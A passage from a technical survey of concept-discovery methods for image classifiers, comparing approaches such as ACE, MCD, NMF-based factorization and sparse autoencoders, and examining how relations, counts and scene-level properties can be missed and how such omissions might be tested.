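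For each photograph, ABC groups the channels whose maps are similar and averages each group, which typically gives three to eight maps. It runs SLIC on these maps instead of on the photograph. It selects the segment from each map that best matches the most active 5%, and crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle around that segment. The network processes the crop at its original size, so ABC avoids CRAFT's magnification. ABC then averages over positions and applies NMF, as CRAFT does. It tries different numbers of concepts, discards incoherent concepts and can merge nearly identical ones.

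In one study, 216 participants saw an image and chose which of three groups showed the same concept. They scored 95% on ABC's concepts and 69% on CRAFT's. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that random crops made some of CRAFT's groups confusing, and that CRAFT's default of ten concepts produced overlapping ones. ABC removes such overlap by filtering and merging, so better crops may explain only part of the difference. The two methods had similar fidelity when the researchers hid concepts in the images.

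ABC's crops depend on the network, but each is still a single rectangle. If a channel responds to muddy prints in two corners of an image, its map can show both, but ABC selects only one segment from that map.

### Concepts as subspaces

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) object that ACE segments images without using the model, so the segments may not correspond to anything the model represents. ACE does use the network to group the segments, but only after their boundaries are fixed. The same objection applies to random crops. MCD, which returns to whole photographs, avoids it by working with position vectors.

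NMF represents each concept by one direction, so it may need two directions for grass if the network represents near and distant grass differently. MCD, and later HU-MCD, represent each concept by a flat subspace instead. A single plane could contain both directions and every mixture of them.

To find the subspaces, MCD uses sparse subspace clustering. It tries to write each position vector φᵢ as a weighted sum of a few others:

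φᵢ ≈ Σⱼ rⱼᵢφⱼ, with rᵢᵢ = 0

A weighted sum of a few vectors can usually reproduce another vector in the same subspace, so large weights connect vectors that belong together. Suppose three vectors for bodywork are (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (5, 5, 0), and two for wheels are (0, 0, 1), which is faint, and (0, 0, 10), which is strong. The third bodywork vector is the sum of the other two, and the faint wheel is a tenth of the strong one. No combination of bodywork vectors can produce a wheel, so the weights connect bodywork only to bodywork and wheels only to wheels. K-means with two clusters would put the faint wheel with the bodywork, because it is closer to those vectors than to the strong wheel.

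The full procedure has four steps:

1. MCD calculates the weights for a random sample of position vectors.
2. It removes outliers, using the total size of their weights, and recalculates the rest.
3. It uses spectral clustering, which divides a network of connections into tightly linked groups, to sort the remaining vectors.
4. It applies PCA to each group and keeps enough directions to span the group's main variation.

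MCD then splits any position vector into one part for each concept and a remainder. The length of a part is the strength of that concept at that position. For the vector (2, 3, 4), the bodywork part is (2, 3, 0), with length 3.6, and the wheel part is (0, 0, 4), with length 4. As in ICE, a concept's map can cover several separate areas. Unlike an NMF score, the length doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite.

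Vielhaben and colleagues compared versions of the method on ten ImageNet classes, giving each enough concepts to cover half of the class weights by their completeness measure:

| Method | Average number of concepts | Average directions per concept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

The MCD paper concludes that MCD is more concise than PCA because it needs about 30 times fewer concepts. But each MCD concept is a subspace, and together these subspaces contain more directions than the PCA concepts do, so the explanation is shorter only if each subspace means one thing to a person. The paper also labels the PCA version "ICE", although Zhang and colleagues recommend NMF for ICE, so the comparison doesn't show how many concepts ICE would need in its usual form.

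They also removed concepts from the photographs, most important first, and filled the gaps to match the surrounding pixels. The network's accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE or the k-means version. PCA tended to put the whole object into one concept. In a photograph of a golden retriever, it didn't separate the head from the fur, while MCD did.

Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately add nothing to make the concepts easier to understand, because that could make a model appear more interpretable than it is. They accept that non-experts may find the results confusing at first. Participants in the later HU-MCD study did find MCD's concepts even harder to match than ACE's.

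## Which non-contiguous concepts does factorization still miss?

Deep Feature Factorization, ICE and MCD take their vectors from whole photographs, so the evidence for a concept no longer has to lie in one connected piece. But each row of their matrix describes only one position. Collins and colleagues call the matrix a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows doesn't affect the factorization. This limits the kinds of concept factorization can find.

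### Shuffling the rows

Suppose Π is a matrix that reorders the rows of V. If the scores in S move with their rows, the total error stays the same:

‖ΠV − ΠSP‖² = ‖V − SP‖²

For a given P, the scores at each position depend only on the vector at that position. The directions in P that best fit the original matrix therefore also best fit the shuffled one, even if the shuffle moves rows from one photograph to another.

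Factorization can handle scattered evidence, such as the muddy prints, but it can miss a spatial relation between objects, such as a cup being on a laptop. If the vectors at the cup describe only the cup and those at the laptop describe only the laptop, a photograph of the cup beside the laptop could produce the same rows in a different order, and factorization would find the same concepts. An analyst could still notice that the cup is above the laptop, because the program puts the scores back in their original positions to draw each concept's map. But "on a laptop" would not be one of the concepts, so it would get no share of the class score.

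At the last feature map of ResNet-50, however, the class score doesn't depend on the order either, because it depends only on the average of the position vectors, which shuffling doesn't change. If the score depends on whether the cup is on the laptop, the position vectors must already encode this. At earlier layers, this information may exist only in the arrangement of the vectors, because later filters haven't yet combined the positions.

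### Relations that look like objects

Even when a position vector encodes a relation, NMF may not return the relation as a separate concept. Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to red, to blue, and to red with blue somewhere to its right. In a picture with a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, the red square's vector is (1, 0, 1) and the blue square's is (0, 1, 0). If every picture of the class has this arrangement, NMF can fit the data exactly with those two vectors as its directions. The directions' maps would highlight the red squares and the blue squares, so an analyst would probably name them "red square" and "blue square", even though the first direction also encodes the relation.

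Adding mirror images from another class would help, because the red square's vector in those images is (1, 0, 0), and fitting all three vectors exactly takes three directions. But ICE factorizes each class separately, so its matrix doesn't include the mirror images.

### Counts, sparse textures and haze

Adding up a concept's scores over all positions measures area, so it fails to count coins for the same reason that tallying segments does. NMF can recover the number only if the vectors encode it, as they partly did in Huang and Chang's counting transformer. Even then, NMF with few directions could leave the number in the residual, because it minimizes squared error and the number of coins may change the vectors much less than the coins' appearance does.

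For a texture of widely spaced spots, one direction can describe every spot, but a "spotted" concept needs vectors that each depend on several spots. The theoretical receptive field in a late layer is usually wide enough to cover several spots, but pixels near its edge may have little influence on the vector.

Factorization handles haze better than clustering does. Suppose haze shifts every vector by the same amount, and the photographs show ten materials. K-means would need 20 clusters to separate each material with and without haze. A factorization would need only 11 directions, ten for the materials and one for the haze.

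This works in NMF only if haze raises some of the activations. Haze lowers contrast, so it may lower them instead. Suppose haze multiplies the vector for a thick muddy print, (6, 2), by 0.8, giving (4.8, 1.6). NMF would fit this by reducing the mud score from 2 to 1.6, so the explanation would show less mud and no haze.

### When a position encodes what is elsewhere

Large receptive fields and attention can bring information about a relation or a whole scene to a single position, but the concept's map may then highlight places that don't contain the evidence for it.

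Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much the vector for one part of an object reveals about its other parts. They divided photographs of birds and faces into parts and trained a linear classifier on each part's vector to predict attributes, such as the colour of a wing. They then calculated a part specificity score:

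part specificity = precision using the right part − precision using the other parts

If a head vector described only the head, it should be much worse than a wing vector at predicting the colour of the wing. But head and wing colours often go together in real birds, so a low score alone doesn't prove that information has leaked. Aniraj and colleagues therefore calculated the score in two ways. With late masking, the network processed the whole photograph, and they averaged the tokens inside each part afterwards. With early masking, they prevented the parts from exchanging information in any layer:

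| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the right part beat the wrong ones by only about 2 to 6 percentage points. Early masking made a large difference on faces, where attributes such as "has hat" and "is smiling" are less closely related than the colours of a bird.

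The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Late masking averaged the tokens of a part, while early masking used a copy of the [CLS] token, an extra token that summarises an image, and restricted that copy to information from the part. The networks were also all vision transformers, so the results don't show how much information leaks between positions in ResNet-50.

Leakage can matter a great deal in medicine. Aniraj and colleagues checked on chest X-rays whether the part that best predicted a condition overlapped with the area radiologists had marked. For RAD DINO, a network trained on such images, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. The largest gain was for a collapsed lung, from 40% to 90%, but every score they report for that condition is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the test included only about ten such images. Early masking made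 the result slightly worse for lung lesions.

Early masking has its own drawback, because a cup's tokens can't encode that the cup is on the laptop if they can't use information from the laptop's tokens. The exchange of information between tokens that makes the maps unreliable also makes relations available at single positions.

One solution is to let patches exchange information and then trace each concept back to the pixels. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, did this for concepts in CLIP. The most active patches often differed from the patches that caused the activation. A "roaring face" concept, for example, required eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Inserting the traced patches into images restored the concept better than inserting the patches where it was most active.

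### Sparse autoencoders

The concepts in that study came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which much recent work on vision transformers uses in place of NMF. An SAE converts a vector v into concept scores s, then rebuilds the vector from them:

s = φ(W_enc v), v̂ = W_dec s

Here φ replaces negative values with zero, and W_dec contains the concept directions. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize

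‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The second term adds up the scores, so a larger λ leaves fewer concepts active. Some SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the highest scores.

An SAE differs from NMF mainly in how it obtains the scores. NMF has to solve a small minimization for every new vector. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that an SAE instead trains a neural network to compute the scores. For the kitchen floor, the network could learn to score mud with the earlier formula, 0.4v₁ − 0.2v₂, and tile with −0.2v₁ + 0.6v₂.

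*Archetypal SAE* (2025) adds that SAEs can use standard deep learning training methods, which makes them practical for very large image collections. An SAE can therefore learn thousands of concepts, often more than the layer has channels, from many classes together. Learning from many classes together provides the contrast between classes that ICE lacks. SAE directions can also contain negative numbers, which suits transformers because their activations can be negative.

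SAEs still have the row-shuffling problem. For example, the SAE in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) learned from patch vectors drawn at random, without their neighbours. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues object that this treats the concepts in different patches as independent, which they aren't in natural images. Their Spatial-SAE adds dependencies between positions, so shuffling the patches would change the result. It beat standard SAEs in an average of 96% of comparisons on synthetic data and gave more interpretable concepts on DINOv2, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately.

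Spatial-SAE is based on a Markov field, a statistical model in which each position usually depends directly on its neighbours. This should help keep one object from splitting into several concepts, but it is less clear that it would help with a relation between two distant objects.

### ConceptScope

Choi and Lim trained ConceptScope's SAE on token vectors from CLIP, using ImageNet photographs. Such SAEs typically have 16 or 32 times as many concepts as the layer has channels. To score a whole image, ConceptScope averages each concept's activation over the image's patches. A language model that can process images names each concept from the photographs and regions where it is most active.

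Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on six labelled datasets. For each label, they used training images to choose the one SAE concept that predicted it best. They compared the results with those from captions written by LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images in words. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

| Type of label | ConceptScope | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 |
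| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Factorization can evidently recover some concepts that involve more than an object or a part. But the result for actions doesn't show that ConceptScope found relations. A concept for horses would predict "riding a horse" well if most horses in the dataset had riders. The score for textures is surprisingly low, because textures should be easy to detect in single patches. Choi and Lim attribute the low score to the limits of what CLIP encodes. Another possible reason is that a texture category corresponds to several SAE concepts, while the test allows only one.

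Another test used 2,000 photographs with outlines for 150 categories, such as people and sky. ConceptScope's maps scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for LLaVA-NeXT's attention maps. ConceptScope did best on large regions such as lakes and worse on small objects, because each patch covers many pixels.

ConceptScope also uses the maps to decide whether a concept is essential to a class or merely appears with it. It hides the region where the concept is active, then shows only that region, and measures how well each version matches the class name. If P is the match for the full photograph, the alignment score for one photograph is

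½ (P / P with the region hidden + P with only the region visible / P)

ConceptScope averages the score over the photographs of a class and treats concepts with unusually high scores as essential.

This method is unsuitable for scene-level concepts. Suppose "foggy" is active at every position in a photograph of a lighthouse. Hiding its region hides the whole photograph, which might reduce the match from 0.25 to 0.20. Showing only its region leaves the photograph unchanged, so the match stays at 0.25. The alignment score is then ½(1.25 + 1), or about 1.13. If a small rock has no effect when hidden and a match of 0.20 when shown alone, its score is ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.9. Fog would seem more essential to lighthouses than the rock, but only because its region includes the lighthouse.

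### The Concept Foundation Model

In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) designed their Concept Foundation Model to keep each concept in the right place. Before training the SAE, they smooth CLIP's patch vectors by pooling patches that another network, DINO, represents similarly. The SAE has 8,192 concepts and uses an average of 12 per patch. They trained it on CC12M, about 12 million captioned images.

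CFM uses a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to rebuild each vector from a small group of concepts, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on. The smallest group tends to learn broad concepts such as "boat", and the larger groups add details.

CFM also finds relationships between concepts. "Turtle" counts as a parent of "turtle shell" if "turtle" is nearly always active in the patches where "turtle shell" is active. Wittenmayer and colleagues require both concepts to be active in the same patch so that "cow" and "field" don't become related just because cows often stand in fields. This rule also excludes relations between separate objects, such as a cup on a laptop.

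Online workers rated about 1,000 of CFM's concepts. They found more than half mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of their ratings were at least "somewhat consistent". On ImageNet, a linear classifier using CFM's concepts was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for one using CLIP's original features.

CFM's results on Places365, a collection of photographs of different kinds of places, are more relevant to scene-level concepts. CFM was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for CLIP's features. So patch concepts can preserve most of the information needed to recognise a scene, even if no single concept represents it. But a swimming hole is easy to recognise from water and rocks, and Places365 doesn't test whether CFM can distinguish a foggy swimming hole from a clear one, or a crowded one from an empty one.

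### Concepts that are active away from the object

Some of the clearest examples of concepts that segments would miss come from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 concepts on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 turns each photograph into 261 tokens of 768 numbers, and the SAE keeps about eight concepts active per token.

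For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts for classification was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Unlike ordinary background concepts, these "Elsewhere" concepts disappear when the animal does. Fel and colleagues interpret them as meaning "not the object, but the object exists".

If ACE cut a piece of grass out of an image of a rabbit on grass and passed it through the network alone, the Elsewhere concept would be inactive because there would be no rabbit. If ACE cut out the rabbit instead, there would be no grass for the concept to be active on. The grey fill around the rabbit might activate it, but ACE would then display a picture of a rabbit, and an analyst would have no reason to suspect that the concept is active outside the animal.

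Factorizing the tokens of the whole photograph finds the concept, but the concept's map highlights the grass, which misleadingly suggests that the classifier relies on the background. Fel and colleagues found the real cause by hiding parts of the image and checking when the concept disappeared.

It is less certain that the network uses these concepts as a kind of negation. Background tokens might just contain information about the rabbit, as a bird's head vector contains information about its wing. The importance measure may also favour Elsewhere concepts. It multiplies a concept's average activation by its weight for the class, so a concept active across most of the background can rank highly even with a moderate weight.

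DINOv2 also has four register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image. Hundreds of the SAE's concepts were active only on these tokens, compared with one for the [CLS] token. The register concepts seemed to represent properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting and artistic style. This suggests that factorization can find scene-level concepts if its matrix includes tokens that encode them. Fel and colleagues interpreted the concepts by inspecting examples, so it is less certain what they represent than which tokens they are active on.

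A method that factorizes only patch tokens would miss every concept that appears only on the registers. A token's position can also become a concept. Three of the SAE's concepts were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. They could help locate a cup and a laptop separately, but they don't encode that one is on top of the other.

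### One vector for the whole image

Another option is to factorize one vector per image. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as the usual way to train SAEs on images, but uses patch vectors itself.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use the single vector that CLIP produces for an image. CLIP also converts text into vectors, so SpLiCE can use words as its concept directions. Its vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, after some filtering. If z is the image vector and the columns of C are the word vectors, SpLiCE looks for non-negative weights w that minimize

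‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

In the experiments, SpLiCE usually left 5 to 20 words with weights above zero. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that SpLiCE uses a fixed dictionary instead of learning one. Its concepts therefore have names from the start, but it can't find a concept that its vocabulary doesn't cover. Bhalla and colleagues encountered this problem on ImageNet, where many animals have names too long or too specific for the vocabulary, such as "red-breasted merganser".

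SpLiCE can name properties of a whole picture, such as "macro shot" for one photograph and black and white for another. Neither concept has an outline, and SpLiCE gives no location for any concept because it works from a single vector for the whole image. If it returned "fog", an analyst couldn't tell from the concept weights whether the evidence was a pale horizon or a dim lamp post.

Factorization may also miss some scene-level concepts that CLIP encodes. The theory behind SpLiCE treats camera orientation and lighting as noise, although its own examples show that CLIP encodes colour and camera distance. SpLiCE's words often reconstructed the image vectors no more accurately than random directions did, even though the words preserved most of CLIP's ability to classify images. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly non-semantic, but it could include lighting effects that some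 classifiers use.

Relations also remain difficult. Bhalla and colleagues placed two images in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the combined image's vector from the vectors of the two originals. For ImageNet photographs, the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, which would be the same if the images swapped places. The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction. About 42% of the real vector's squared length is therefore unexplained (1 − 0.76²), and some of that could encode the arrangement. They didn't test whether swapping the images changed the vector.

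*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tries to recover locations for image-level concepts. It trains SAEs on both patch tokens and [CLS] tokens, then uses gradients to find which patch concepts influence each [CLS] concept. It shifts the patch vectors along the directions of those patch concepts and generates a new image from them, so an analyst can see what the [CLS] concept depends on. For a foggy street, this could show whether the concept depends on the pale horizon, the faded lamp posts or both.

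## How can one tell that a discovery method has missed a concept?

ACE's intruder and naming tests cover only the groups it returned, so deleting the tyres from its concepts for police vans would hardly change the results. To detect an omission, one has to compare the list of concepts with something outside it, such as the network's behaviour or a set of concepts planted in the images.

### Adding and removing concepts

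Ghorbani and colleagues tested how ACE's concepts affect the network's classification of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They segmented each photograph as ACE does and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then added or removed the segments of one concept after another, starting with the most important. Adding the top five concepts brought accuracy to "within 80%" of the original, presumably meaning at least four-fifths of it. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly.

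The top concepts clearly include much of the evidence that the network needs. But the test detects omissions poorly, because it assigns every segment to some concept. A foggy segment might go to "road" or "sky". Adding all the concepts would then restore the whole photograph, and the original accuracy, even if none of them represented fog. The added segments presumably also return to their original places, so the test restores their arrangement too.

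Another difficulty is that five concepts can cover a small or a large share of a picture. In their removal test, Vielhaben and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They avoided the test that adds concepts because the missing areas would need very realistic filling for the pictures to resemble ordinary photographs. They also point out that a method could make accuracy fall fastest by putting the whole object into one concept, which would explain very little.

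### Does the network need the arrangement?

The stitching test bears more directly on relations. Ghorbani and colleagues found that Inception-V3 could still recognise many classes from four patches placed at random on a blank image. (Their paper puts random chance at 0.001%, but one in 1,000 is 0.1%.)

For those classes, an explanation that lists only patches may leave out little that matters. But this doesn't prove that the network ignores arrangement in ordinary photographs. It might use both a zebra's stripes and its outline, either of which is enough on a blank background. In a photograph of a zebra-striped sofa, the outline could determine the network's answer.

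The test also has no version with the same four patches in their natural positions. If accuracy for a class were 40% with random positions and 70% with natural ones, the arrangement would matter. If it were 40% in both, the drop in accuracy would have to come from something else, such as the missing background. The patches probably came from the training photographs that ACE used for discovery, so they may also have been unusually easy for the network to recognise.

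Ghorbani and colleagues connect their result with two findings from 2018 and 2019. Brendel and Bethge built BagNets, networks that score small patches separately and average the scores:

class score = (1/n) Σᵢ w · φ(patch i)

Here φ is the vector for a patch and w holds the weights of the class. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so a BagNet can't use a relation between distant objects. BagNets still did surprisingly well on ImageNet, so much of the benchmark can be solved without such relations. Another network with similar accuracy might still use them.

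The other finding, by Geirhos and colleagues, was that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They tended to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. A network that prefers texture to outline may still be sensitive to arrangement, since it could rely on the textures of two objects and also on which one is on top. Geirhos and colleagues also found that training could increase the bias towards shape, so the preference for texture isn't fixed in these networks.

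It is harder to tell whether newer models rely more on shape and arrangement. Vielhaben and colleagues compared the original ResNet-50 with a version trained by a newer procedure and with Swin, a vision transformer. For estate cars, the original network's concepts looked like the body, windows, roof, wheels and street, while the other two networks' concepts covered broader views of the car. A broader concept could include more of the arrangement, but the researchers didn't rearrange any parts to test this. Their summary also contradicts this comparison by describing the newer ResNet's concepts as narrower than the original's. The transformers that Lepori and colleagues studied used a relation between objects, but only after training on a task that required it. To find out whether a current classifier needs the arrangement, one would have to repeat the stitching test on it, with natural positions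 as a control.

### Completeness as recovered accuracy

Instead of hiding pieces of the image, one can discard everything except the concept scores and check how well the network still works. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a completeness score. They measure how strongly each position vector matches each concept direction and set weak matches to zero. A small network, g, then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from these scores, and the rest of the original network, h, classifies the result. If v(x) is the list of concept scores for image x, the completeness score is

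η = (best accuracy of h(g(v(x))) − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

For example, with 50 equally common classes, chance accuracy is 2%. If the original network is right 90% of the time and the rebuilt version 81%, completeness is 0.79/0.88, or about 0.90. ICE's fidelity measures make a similar comparison, but they rebuild the activations directly from the factorization instead of training g.

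Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that make this score high. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, their method looked for 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. It found a more complete set of concepts than the other methods they compared, including ACE, and its score stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings.

A low completeness score is a warning that concepts may be missing, but we can't infer from it how much is missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer depends on whether the number of properties present is odd or even. Suppose there are ten properties, each present in half of the images and independent of the others. Someone who knows nine of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, so completeness is 0. Adding the tenth raises it to 1, even though only one property was missing.

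The gap also doesn't identify the missing concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users respond to a low score by labelling additional concepts that might be relevant, but they must still guess which ones to label. Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the discovered concepts, so a missing concept gets no share. The gap may even have another cause, such as a g that is too small or poorly trained.

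### Full completeness with a missing relation

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a simpler form of the score's main term for one yes-or-no concept c and a classifier whose output h is +1 or −1:

S = ½ + ½ [ |average h when c is present| × share with c + |average h when c is absent| × share without c ]

S is how often one could correctly guess the classifier's answer from the concept alone. Suppose half of a set of floor photographs show mud, and the classifier answers "dirty" for 90% of the muddy floors and 20% of the others. If "dirty" counts as 1 and the other answer as −1, its average outputs are 0.8 and −0.6, and S is 0.85.

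In the pictures with a red square and a blue square, the class depends on which square is on the left. The red square is present in every picture, and the classifier outputs +1 for half of them, so its average output is 0 and S is ½. Adding "blue square" leaves S at ½ because the blue square is always present too. After subtracting chance, completeness is 0, which shows that the two concepts leave out information the classifier uses, in this case the squares' relative position.

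But Yeh and colleagues keep a separate score for each concept at every position. With a 7 × 7 grid and two concepts, g receives 98 numbers, which encode where the red and blue squares are, so it could learn to rebuild activations that depend on the order of the squares. Completeness would then be 1, although the list of concepts would still contain only "red square" and "blue square". The relation between the squares would be in g, which the explanation doesn't show.

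The same problem could affect their results on animals. The concepts they describe include grass, ears, faces and a view of sky or ocean, each of which can appear in a single patch. A completeness score above 0.9 doesn't mean the network uses only these concepts, because g could combine them according to their positions.

One could check this by calculating completeness again with each concept's scores averaged over all positions. If completeness fell from 1 to 0, as it would for the two squares, the positions must matter. Another test would be needed to tell whether they matter because of a relation between the concepts or just because of where the concepts are in the frame.

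Completeness can also be high because the test photographs are too alike. Suppose a network gives its answer only when a cup is on top of a laptop. If every cup in the photographs stands on a laptop, the concepts "cup" and "laptop" predict that answer perfectly, even though they leave out the cup's position. No score based on those photographs could reveal the omission, because that requires pictures of cups beside laptops.

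### Completeness as a share of the class weights

MCD measures completeness without training g. It splits the weights of a class, w, into a part that lies within the concepts' subspaces and a part, w⊥, that is perpendicular to all of them. The score is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Vielhaben and colleagues calculated how much of each network's weights five concepts covered for estate cars. The share was 0.89 for the original ResNet-50, 0.84 for Swin and only 0.49 for the newer ResNet-50. Across ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of the newer ResNet-50's weights than three covered of the original's. Five clear concepts can therefore cover most of one network's weights but only about half of another's, even when the two networks have the same design.

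Completeness can be high even when the concepts miss a large part of the class score for a particular photograph, because the formula uses only the weights. Suppose the weights w are (3, 1) and the concepts cover only the first direction. Completeness is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If a photograph's activations are (1, 10), the concepts contribute 3 to the class score and the remainder contributes 10.

MCD shows the remainder for each photograph and a map of where it is active. In a police van example, the remainder mainly covered the background and was the only part that lowered the score. The map can direct an analyst to a region, but the analyst still has to work out what about that region mattered.

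A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the concepts have the right names, either, because enough directions will cover all the weights regardless of what the directions represent. As with NMF, a concept labelled "red square" could also encode that blue is to the square's right. The directions could then cover all the weights even though no label mentions that relation.

When there is a gap, an analyst can look for pairs of photographs that have nearly the same concept scores but get different predictions. In each pair, the network is responding to something the scores leave out. If the pairs have similar scores for road, lamp posts and cars, but one photograph is usually foggy and the other clear, fog is a good candidate for the missing concept. An analyst can find missing relations between objects this way only if the scores are averaged over positions, because rearranging the objects changes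 the scores at individual positions.

### Images with planted concepts

With artificial images, researchers can decide in advance which concepts determine the class, then count how many of them a method finds. Yeh and colleagues drew pictures in which each of 15 shapes had a 50% chance of appearing, with random colours and locations. They trained a network to predict 15 labels that depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was positive when exactly one of two shapes was present.

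Each method returned five concepts. Participants saw the ten patches closest to each concept and chose the shape they had in common. There were 20 participants, each of whom tested two methods, so eight people judged each method:

| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 | Answers that matched the most common choice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE with superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
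| K-means on patches | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| PCA on patches | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With superpixels, people agreed on what they saw almost every time, yet ACE had missed nearly half of the relevant shapes. This is direct evidence that one can't detect an omission from agreement about the returned concepts. The result also shows that ACE can miss concepts that suit it well, since each shape is a compact object.

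Ranking, as well as segmentation, may explain why ACE missed some of the shapes. ACE formed 15 clusters, and the researchers kept the five with the highest TCAV scores, so some of the missing shapes may have been among the ten they discarded. They note that TCAV can fail when a concept's effect depends on another concept, as it does in several of the labels. ACE also returned the same shape twice and returned an irrelevant one. The researchers' own method had the advantage of being trained directly for completeness on a problem with exactly five relevant shapes.

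Nicolson and colleagues designed a dataset, Elements, to study CAVs. Each picture has four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. Every combination of these properties, such as "striped triangles", has its own class, so a network has to represent all three properties to be accurate. In one version, some classes also depend on which half of the picture an object is in. For "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV score was high for stripes on the left, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from that of random CAVs. ACE would have trouble with this class because it resizes the segments it cuts out, which removes a triangle's position.

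Elements also exposed the opposite mistake. In a version where only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class of striped triangles, although colour was irrelevant to the label. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so it probably wasn't relying on red. A test for omissions should penalise such false findings too, because otherwise a method could do well by returning as many concepts as possible.

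Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so removing a part to test the network doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of picture. One of their tests compares the parts that an explanation marks as important with a set of parts that is enough to identify the species:

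score = (number of parts in both sets) / (number of parts in the sufficient set)

If the beak and tail are enough but the explanation marks the beak and wings, the score is ½. When several sets of parts are enough, the test uses the one that overlaps most with the explanation. A separate test penalises explanations for marking irrelevant parts.

None of these three datasets plants a relation between objects, a count or a sparse texture:

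| Dataset | What determines the class | Closest it comes to a non-contiguous concept |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' shapes | Which of five shapes are present | Combinations such as "one but not both" |
| Elements | An object's colour, shape and texture | Which half of the picture the object is in |
| FunnyBirds | The designs of five parts | Parts that come in pairs, such as eyes |

The number of objects in an Elements image can vary, but Nicolson and colleagues fixed it at four. The spots and stripes in Elements lie inside single objects 48 to 80 pixels wide. Hesse and colleagues argue that testing explanations beyond individual concepts "is not yet sensible", since most methods report the importance of each feature separately. That is a fair reason for their design, but their test therefore does not penalize a method for leaving out relations.

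### A test for the missing kinds

A suitable test could use pairs of pictures that differ only in the planted property, with a separate network trained on each kind of pair:

| Property | Picture with it | Matching picture without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | A red square to the left of a blue one | The same squares, swapped |
| Count | Five coins | Three coins |
| Sparse texture | Nine small spots, far apart | One spot three times as wide |
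| Scene | Haze that thickens with distance | The same average loss of contrast everywhere |

The single large spot has the same area as the nine small ones, so the network can't succeed by measuring how much of the picture is dark. With coins, the network could use edge length instead. Three coins 80 pixels wide have about the same total area as five coins 62 pixels wide, but the three have about 750 pixels of edge and the five have about 970. The coins' sizes would have to vary enough that neither total area nor total edge length predicted how many there were.

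The researchers would first check that the network had learned the property by testing it on new pairs. They could then ask three questions about each discovery method. Does any concept's score differ reliably between the two pictures in a pair? Does changing that score change the network's answer? Can people who see only the concept's examples identify the property? For a direction for "red, with blue to its right", the first two answers might be yes and the third no, because its examples would look like plain red squares.

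Each picture should also contain an easy concept, such as a star, that affects a second label. If a method misses the star, its problem is more general than an inability to represent relations. Another useful control is a network trained on the same pictures to recognise only the star. If a method reports that the order of the squares is important to both networks, it is describing the pictures rather than what each network uses.
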